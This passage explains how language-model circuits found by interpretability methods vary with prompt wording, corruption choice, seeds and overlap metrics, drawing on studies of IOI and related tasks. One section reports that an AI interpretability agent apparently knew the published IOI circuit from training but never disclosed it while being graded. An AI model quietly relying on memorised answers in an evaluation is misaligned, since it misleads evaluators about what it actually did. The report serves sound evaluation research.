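The sparse model closest to the dense one in test loss had no more overlap between its circuits for different wordings than the dense model did. Among the sparse models, those with fewer weights had more overlap between wordings, but also more overlap between the circuits for the two different tasks. A very sparse model may have fewer parts and reuse them for everything. Wu and colleagues find no strong evidence that sparsity merges the circuits for different wordings. Those circuits still overlap far more than chance, since two random sets of 5.2% of the edges would overlap by only about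 0.03.

### The same head with different inputs

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced IOI circuits for individual prompts with a method called ACC++. It uses no patching and no corrupted prompt, so differences between its circuits can't come from the choice of corruption. The method works backwards:

1. It takes an attention head and a token that the head attends to.
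2. It splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components, and splits each contribution into directions that the head can read.
3. It removes the most influential pieces until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. These pieces are the signals behind the head's choice.
4. It repeats the process for the heads that sent the signals.

Two circuits count as similar only if the same components communicate through the same directions. The prompts used 15 wordings, each with the two names in both orders. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed smaller clusters based on wording.

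In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 belongs to the circuit for both name orders, but very different signals direct its attention in each. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attends to the name with that mark. When the indirect object comes first, this mark would identify the wrong name, and the head relies instead on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

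A language model wrote and judged these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. The clusters don't depend on the descriptions. Whether GPT-2 small has one IOI circuit or two therefore depends partly on whether a researcher compares heads or the signals between them.

### Prompts that should break the IOI circuit

According to Wang and colleagues, the IOI circuit finds the repeated name and suppresses it. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the published circuit on prompts where this method should fail. In one kind, "Mary was happy" follows the opening clause of the usual prompt, so both names appear twice. Another kind also includes "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" appears three times. They used 200 prompts of each kind and measured the logit difference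 between "Mary" and "John".

| Prompt | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | none needed |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model became less certain, as expected, but the circuit hardly did. With three occurrences of "Mary", the circuit's logit difference was 2.6 times the model's.

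Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. The published circuit includes the paths that carry the signal from S2 that "John" is repeated, but no such paths for a repeated "Mary". The test replaces everything outside the circuit with its mean, which removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated. The remaining heads then suppress "John" and produce the right answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

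The team then used path patching to look for new circuits on the altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads and kept all 110 original edges, adding 10 edges for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. With the added edges, the circuit's logit difference fell below the model's. They concluded that the model reuses its circuit instead of switching to another.

That seems right at the level of heads. The added edges lead into the same heads from a different token, so a search that ignores token positions wouldn't count most of them as new. But reusing heads doesn't guarantee the same computation, as head 9.9 shows. Name order also mattered, since both the model and the new circuit did better when "Mary" came first.

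### Why paraphrasing seemed to matter so little

Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts and 0.561 when they used bootstrap resampling. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of that study as evidence that rephrasing can change a circuit dramatically. The results are compatible because the two teams compared different things.

| | Wu and colleagues | Méloux and colleagues |
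|---|---|---|
| One circuit for each | prompt | dataset |
| Comparison | prompts from different templates | paraphrased datasets |
| Subject-verb agreement | included | not paraphrased |

Averaging over a dataset can hide differences between its prompts. In the invented example, any dataset with equal numbers of the two wordings gives average effects of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Two such datasets would produce identical circuits, even though edge A matters only for one wording and edge B only for the other.

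The tasks also differ. Méloux and colleagues left subject-verb agreement out of the paraphrasing experiment because its prompts were so simple, but Wu and colleagues found the sharpest split on that task. The 0.799 comes from five combinations of model and task, which range from 0.64 for Llama on Greater-Than to 0.89 for GPT-2 small on IOI. This is good evidence that averaged circuits can persist when prompts for those two tasks are reworded, but it doesn't show that individual prompts use the same edges.

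### Several circuits for the same data

Circuits can also differ when the wording stays the same, because more than one may fit the data. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a small network that makes this easy to see. It has one input $x$, three hidden units and an output:

$$P = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad Q = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad R = x, \quad \text{output} = P - Q + R$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For inputs between 0 and 1, all three units therefore equal $x$, and so does the output. Keeping only P or only R, with the other two units set to zero, also gives $x$. These two circuits share no units, but both match the network perfectly. Both are also complete, since removing either P or R leaves two units that cancel.

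Determining which circuit is right requires an input outside the original range. At −1, for example, R alone and the full network both give −1, while P alone gives 0. A search that removes one unit at a time finds neither circuit, because removing any one unit changes the output.

Statisticians call a problem non-identifiable when the evidence can't single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks trained on simple Boolean functions. The networks were small enough for the team to list every candidate explanation, and in every case several met the usual criteria. Multiple circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have multiple interpretations.

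Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for more than one circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2. They trained a mask to find one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Both searches used zero ablation, so each circuit had to work with every other edge set to zero.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
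| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here means preferring the right name to the wrong one, so 50% is chance. The circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. In further searches, the team found 20 good circuits with less and less in common. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and could still find a good circuit after excluding any one of them.

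Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits coexist in the normal model, unlike backup heads, which take over mainly after an ablation. Their results show that very different circuits can pass the same tests, but coexistence in the normal model is less certain. B works when everything else is zero, as P does in the small network. But removing A leaves 93% of B's edges in place, and the model then performs at chance, so B isn't an independent route that works whenever its edges are present. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal broke the task, so it may have selected for this pattern.

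### Telling the explanations apart

When two searches return different circuits, the model may use different mechanisms for different wordings, several circuits may fit the same data equally well (non-identifiability), or the estimates may be noisy. More than one of these can be true. Méloux and colleagues stress that instability alone doesn't prove non-identifiability, because more prompts or better estimates might remove the instability.

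| Test | Different mechanisms | Several good circuits | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on one wording | much the same circuit | possibly a different circuit | a somewhat different circuit |
| Use many more prompts | circuits still differ by wording | circuits may still differ | differences shrink |
| Run one wording's circuit on the other | works badly | can work well | works well unless the search missed an important edge |

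Bayat Makou and colleagues applied several such tests to a copying task, in which a model sees "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must continue with "D". They varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

Circuits for different token-frequency bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. However, edges found in only one band also improved performance in the others, which is evidence against specialisation. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the computation intact. Repeated runs within one band gave different circuits too, so the differences between bands were weak evidence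 of different mechanisms.

To check that the test could tell different circuits apart, the team ran it on small transformers trained to follow two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer. Ablations had already confirmed that the rules used different components in six models, and the test detected the difference in all six. On the copying task, it could have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same pattern on subject-verb agreement, but they too varied how common the words were rather than the sentence structure.

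Their result therefore doesn't overturn the template experiment. Noise alone can't easily explain the high overlap within each of the two groups of templates. Wu and colleagues report only one pair in detail, so a transfer test across many prompts is still needed. Searching for alternative circuits within a single template, as Chen and colleagues did for IOI as a whole, would also show whether each group has only one circuit or has several, of which the search tends to find one.

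### Evidence for consistency

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) report that the algorithms behind tasks such as IOI persist through training and recur in Pythia models of different sizes. This is evidence against the idea that circuits are arbitrary products of a search. But models of different sizes don't have the same heads or edges, so the consistency must be in the algorithm and the kinds of components that implement it. Two prompts could use different edges, or different signals into the same head, and still fit the same broad description.

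The spectral method in *Beyond Patching* is designed to give consistent results across paraphrases within one model. It computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to each of the model's weights and averages these gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt. In each layer, it then finds the few directions that account for most of the gradients, treating attention heads and MLP weights separately. A head or MLP weight matrix ranks highly if it contributes strongly to those directions and the layer's gradients agree across prompts.

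On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method's ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the published circuit. Across 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, it performed about as well as edge attribution patching and its variants, or better. It doesn't need corrupted prompts to produce its ranking, which removes one choice that can change a circuit.

Averaging over paraphrases before ranking assumes much of the consistency that the method is supposed to find. If one paraphrase depends only on head A and another only on head B, the average gives both heads a moderate score, and the two mechanisms look like one. The method also ranks heads and MLP matrices instead of edges, so it can't show whether the connections between them change. A stronger test would rank the components separately for each paraphrase and compare the rankings.

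## Comparing circuits and reporting how they were found

Researchers have to choose what to compare when deciding whether two prompt wordings, models or search methods give the same circuit. Two circuits can overlap strongly in their heads but weakly in their edges, and either overlap may be close to the level expected by chance.

### The same heads with different edges

Suppose a search finds attention heads A, B and C in two models. In one model they form a chain, and in the other they work in parallel.

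| Circuit | Edges |
|---|---|
| Chain | input → A, A → B, B → C, C → output |
| Parallel | input → A, input → B, input → C, A → output, B → output, C → output |

The two circuits contain the same heads, so the Jaccard index for heads is 1. They share only two of their eight distinct edges, so the index for edges is 0.25. Grouping edges by what they connect gives 2/3, because both circuits have edges from input to head and from head to output, but only the chain has edges between heads. The difference in edges matters because ablating B breaks the whole chain but removes only one of the three contributions in the parallel circuit.

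A test that keeps every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit can't detect this difference, because both circuits become the same graph and get the same score. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that such tests raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

The overlap expected by chance depends on how many items the sets are drawn from. Two random sets of ten heads have an average Jaccard index of about 0.04 if they are drawn from all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but 0.56 if they are drawn from a shortlist of 14. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) therefore compares each overlap with that of random sets of the same size, drawn from the same heads or edges.

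*Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuits found with different random seeds and reports their edge overlap both as a raw score and as a multiple of chance. The raw score was lower on IOI (0.53) than on docstring completion (0.76), but the multiple of chance was higher (205 versus 45). The paper also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one. Containment was 0.93 on IOI, which suggests that the circuits differed mostly in size.

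### Overlap and faithfulness

A circuit can contain many of the right components and still reproduce the behaviour poorly. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found that circuits from EAP, the gradient-based search method, were not always faithful, even though they shared many nodes with circuits found by hand. On IOI, with logit difference as the metric, the faithfulness of EAP circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8. On subject-verb agreement, EAP circuits were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 edges. The other methods avoided this by scoring one edge highly, the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer.

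Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits across tasks in GPT-2 small. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they found with at least 85% faithfulness and ran it on the other tasks. One task was to complete "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania", and another was to complete "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". The two circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two versions of Greater-Than had a similar node overlap, 0.64, but each worked well on the other version.

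Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't represent a one-way relationship. Size probably explains much of this case, because the category circuit was much larger than the others and also did moderately well on unrelated tasks. Node overlap had a correlation of 0.86 with faithfulness across all pairs, but those include circuits with almost nothing in common, which predictably don't transfer, and nearly identical ones, which predictably do. Hanna and colleagues found that overlap was a poor predictor of faithfulness for pairs with moderate overlap, where a prediction would be useful.

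The same thing happens between versions of one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different prompt variants of an entity-binding task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For one pair with an edge overlap of 0.46, using one variant's circuit on the other lowered faithfulness by 53.8 percentage points, while the reverse swap lowered it by 12.1. The overlap compares the top 5% of edges for each variant, so unequal circuit size is a less likely explanation here.

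### A high overlap that came from ties

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied a task whose rules they knew exactly. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In a simple problem, the model has proofs of p and of q and must prove "p and q". In a compositional problem, it must prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, so it must choose the left side and then combine p with q. The names and irrelevant premises varied, but the rules stayed the same.

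They extracted three kinds of graph from each model:

- The core circuit is a compact set of attention outputs and MLP neurons that preserves the model's prediction.
- The extended support graph also includes the components that read information, route it and write it back to the residual stream.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph is the smallest circuit they tested whose loss stays within a set budget.

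They mainly compared an ordinary dense model with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero, both after reinforcement learning. They ranked heads by the number of selected edges passing through them, took the top ten in each model and measured the overlap. They did the same for groups of edges, defined mainly by layer and component type. These are the results for proofs that both models solved; near misses gave the same pattern.

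| What they compared | Overlap | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads, ties broken by head number | 0.666 | 0.199 |
| Top ten heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | not given |
| Top ten groups of edges | 0.163 | 0.126 or 0.155 |

The high overlap between heads came from how the code broke ties. Suppose 100 heads in each model have the same score and only ten can be selected. A rule that takes the lowest-numbered heads picks the same ten in both models, for an overlap of 1. If ties were broken at random, the two sets would share one head on average, for an overlap of about 0.05.

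A significance test didn't reveal the problem. The overlap of 0.666 was far above the baseline (p < 0.001) because the baseline drew heads at random, unlike the actual selection. A baseline has to reproduce every step that could create overlap by itself, including the tie rule.

For groups of edges, the conclusion depends on the baseline. If every group is equally likely to be chosen, the overlap expected by chance is 0.126, and the observed 0.163 is just significant (p = 0.04). If groups with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, the expected overlap is 0.155, and the observed overlap is not significant (p = 0.32). Overlap between the dense model and the models with 25%, 50% and 90% of their weights at zero was more clearly above this weighted baseline. At 50%, for example, it was 0.326, compared with an expected 0.186.

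Sheng and Fu also ranked heads by the measured effect of ablating or patching them, using models from another training seed. The overlap between the dense and sparse models' top ten heads was about 0.006, compared with 0.005 expected by chance. This doesn't show that the models use different algorithms, because head numbers within a layer are arbitrary and two models can perform the same operation in different heads. In one proof that Sheng and Fu examined closely, both models followed the same broad route from early reading to late writing but used different components.

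Repeating the extraction on one model shows how much overlap to expect when nothing has changed. For groups of edges, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80. This was 0.17 to 0.18 above chance in the dense model, but only 0.03 to 0.04 above chance in the sparse model, which had fewer groups to choose from. An overlap of 0.8 can therefore be weak evidence that the search is repeatable.

### Which claims held across extractions

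Sheng and Fu's claims about circuit size were more stable. They started reinforcement learning from three checkpoints: one trained on simple problems, one on compositional problems and one on both in sequence. They ranked these conditions by the share of available nodes that each condition's graphs included. Two extractions of the core circuit gave the same ranking. For the other two graphs, the ranking did not depend on whether they treated the query and key sides of an attention head (what it looks for and what it matches against) as one node or two.

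This agreement holds within each kind of graph, but not between them. The condition trained on both kinds of problem had the smallest core circuits, but its pruning graphs ranked in the middle for size at the main loss budget and were the largest at the strictest budget. A claim that this training method gives smaller circuits therefore applies only to one kind of graph at one threshold.

A third claim concerned nodes that appear in a compositional task's core circuit but not in the circuits for the simple tasks it combines. The condition trained on both kinds of problem had the most of these extra nodes and gained the most from reinforcement learning. In the sparse model, ablating them lowered accuracy on the five compositional tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the matching simple tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is good evidence that the nodes matter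 for combining rules in that model, but in the other three models tested, accuracy on some compositional tasks hardly changed. The evidence linking the nodes to training gains is weaker still, because it depends on two high data points.

### Models trained from different seeds

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture. The five were trained the same way except for the random seed. All six chose the right name on about 99% or more of IOI prompts.

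Each test used two prompts that differed only in which name they repeated, so they had different answers. He and colleagues ran the model on one prompt and replaced the outputs of some heads at the last token with their outputs on the other, called the donor. The test succeeded if the model then preferred the donor's answer. They define circuit size as the smallest number of heads that succeeds often enough:

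$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the success rate for a set of heads $S$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. For each model, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

| Model | Best pair | Best three | Best four | Size at 0.90 | Size at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.466 | 0.905 | 0.982 | 3 | 4 |
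| Seed 21 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 2 | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the five seed models look alike and GPT-2 small looks different, but at 0.95 the seed models also differ from each other. Seeds 49 and 343 passed the lower threshold by less than one percentage point, so even 0.91 would have separated them from the other seeds. Comparing models at different thresholds could also hide a difference. GPT-2 small at 0.90 and seed 49 at 0.95 both need three heads, although GPT-2 small needs one more than seed 49 when both are held to the same threshold.

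The gap between GPT-2 small and the others isn't necessarily due to the seed, because its training recipe also differed. The best pair succeeded only 46.6% of the time in GPT-2 small, against at least 90.5% in every seed model, so this difference is much larger than a threshold effect. Within one seed model, the size at the 0.95 threshold went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. A researcher who compared two of those checkpoints might report a reorganisation when one success rate had only crossed the threshold.

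He and colleagues also ask how many tests it takes to establish such a claim with at most a 5% chance of error. The number grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of tests. Establishing that two heads are enough took a median of 391 tests for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343. Estimating every set's success rate and picking the highest is less reliable, because the best of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. This method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

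Showing that no smaller set works is harder, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. He and colleagues did both for some tasks in larger models. Recalling a country's capital took exactly two heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B and exactly three in the 0.5B and 3B versions, at a threshold of 0.90. A larger model in the same family therefore doesn't necessarily have a larger circuit.

### Published circuits as an answer key

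Researchers often judge a search method by whether it recovers a published circuit, as Conmy and colleagues did for ACDC. This test measures agreement with an earlier analysis, including its omissions. The IOI circuit has no MLP layers because Wang and colleagues didn't consider them, so a method that correctly found an important MLP layer would score lower for including it.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and had it run experiments to work out what each component does. A second model, GPT-5, compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent appeared competitive with human researchers, but so did a version that saw a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own.

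One problem was that the labels used to grade the agent could be wrong. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that doubted the label would have lost points for a reasonable answer.

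The agent could also have already known the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without any data, it listed specific heads by layer and number and described their roles. During the experiments, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, so reading its work would not have revealed that knowledge.

To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Performance barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's performance, though it may have helped when the data were only partly corrupted. IOI is a particularly poor test for such agents, since it is the circuit most likely to appear in their training data.

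As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's output changes. If the heads perform the same function, the change should be small. This test needs no published labels, but it checks only whether a grouping of heads makes sense, not whether the explanation of each group is right.

### A reporting record for an IOI study

The table below is a record of the GPT-2 small experiment by He and colleagues, based on the paper's main text and methods. The last column names the work that recommends reporting each item.

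| Item | What the study used | Alternatives tried | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported object | Smallest set of heads that switches the answer | None given | Sheng and Fu |
| Prompts and corruption | 12 templates and 149 names; only the repeated name changes | No other corruption given | Méloux and colleagues |
| Granularity and component | Attention heads, as nodes | None given | Miller and colleagues |
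| Replacement value | Output on the donor prompt | None given | Miller and colleagues |
| Token positions | Last token only | None given | Miller and colleagues |
| Direction and set | Donor activations into the other run, inside the circuit only | None given | Miller and colleagues |
| Query and key nodes | Not separate; the whole head output changes | None given | Sheng and Fu |
| Metric | Share of pairs on which the model prefers the donor's answer | None given | Heimersheim and Nanda, who advise using several |
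| Search rule | Top 14 heads on 1,024 pairs, then every subset on 2,048 new pairs | Every single head and pair among all 144 | Sheng and Fu |
| Threshold | 0.90, giving three heads | 0.95, giving four of the 14 | Sheng and Fu |
| Ties | None; only one set of three passes | Not needed | Sheng and Fu |
| Performance | Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 succeed on 90.5% of pairs | No test that ablates everything else | Hanna and colleagues |
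| Published scores | Success rates of all 16,384 subsets | Edge scores don't apply | Hanna and colleagues |
| Comparison and baseline | Circuit size in five other models, two heads each at 0.90; no overlap claimed, so no chance baseline | Sizes at 0.95 | Sheng and Fu |
| Stability across samples | No bootstrap overlap given; standard error of the success rate about 0.65 points, calculated from the figures above | None given | Méloux and colleagues |

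For the last line, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap between bootstrapped circuits, ideally above their tentative minimum of 0.8, and the variation in the circuit's error relative to the mean error. The standard error only partly substitutes for these measures, but it shows how fragile the result is. The three heads pass the 90% threshold by 0.5 points, less than one standard error. If their true success rate is 90.5%, a new sample of 2,048 pairs would put them below the threshold about one time in four or five, and the reported size would then probably be four.

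The entry for corruption is the other important gap. All three heads are S-inhibition heads, and the prompts differ only in the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda showed that changing the other names instead reveals the name movers. Repeating the search with that corruption might well return a different set of heads, so the three-head result describes how GPT-2 small handles a change in the repeated name, not the whole IOI task.
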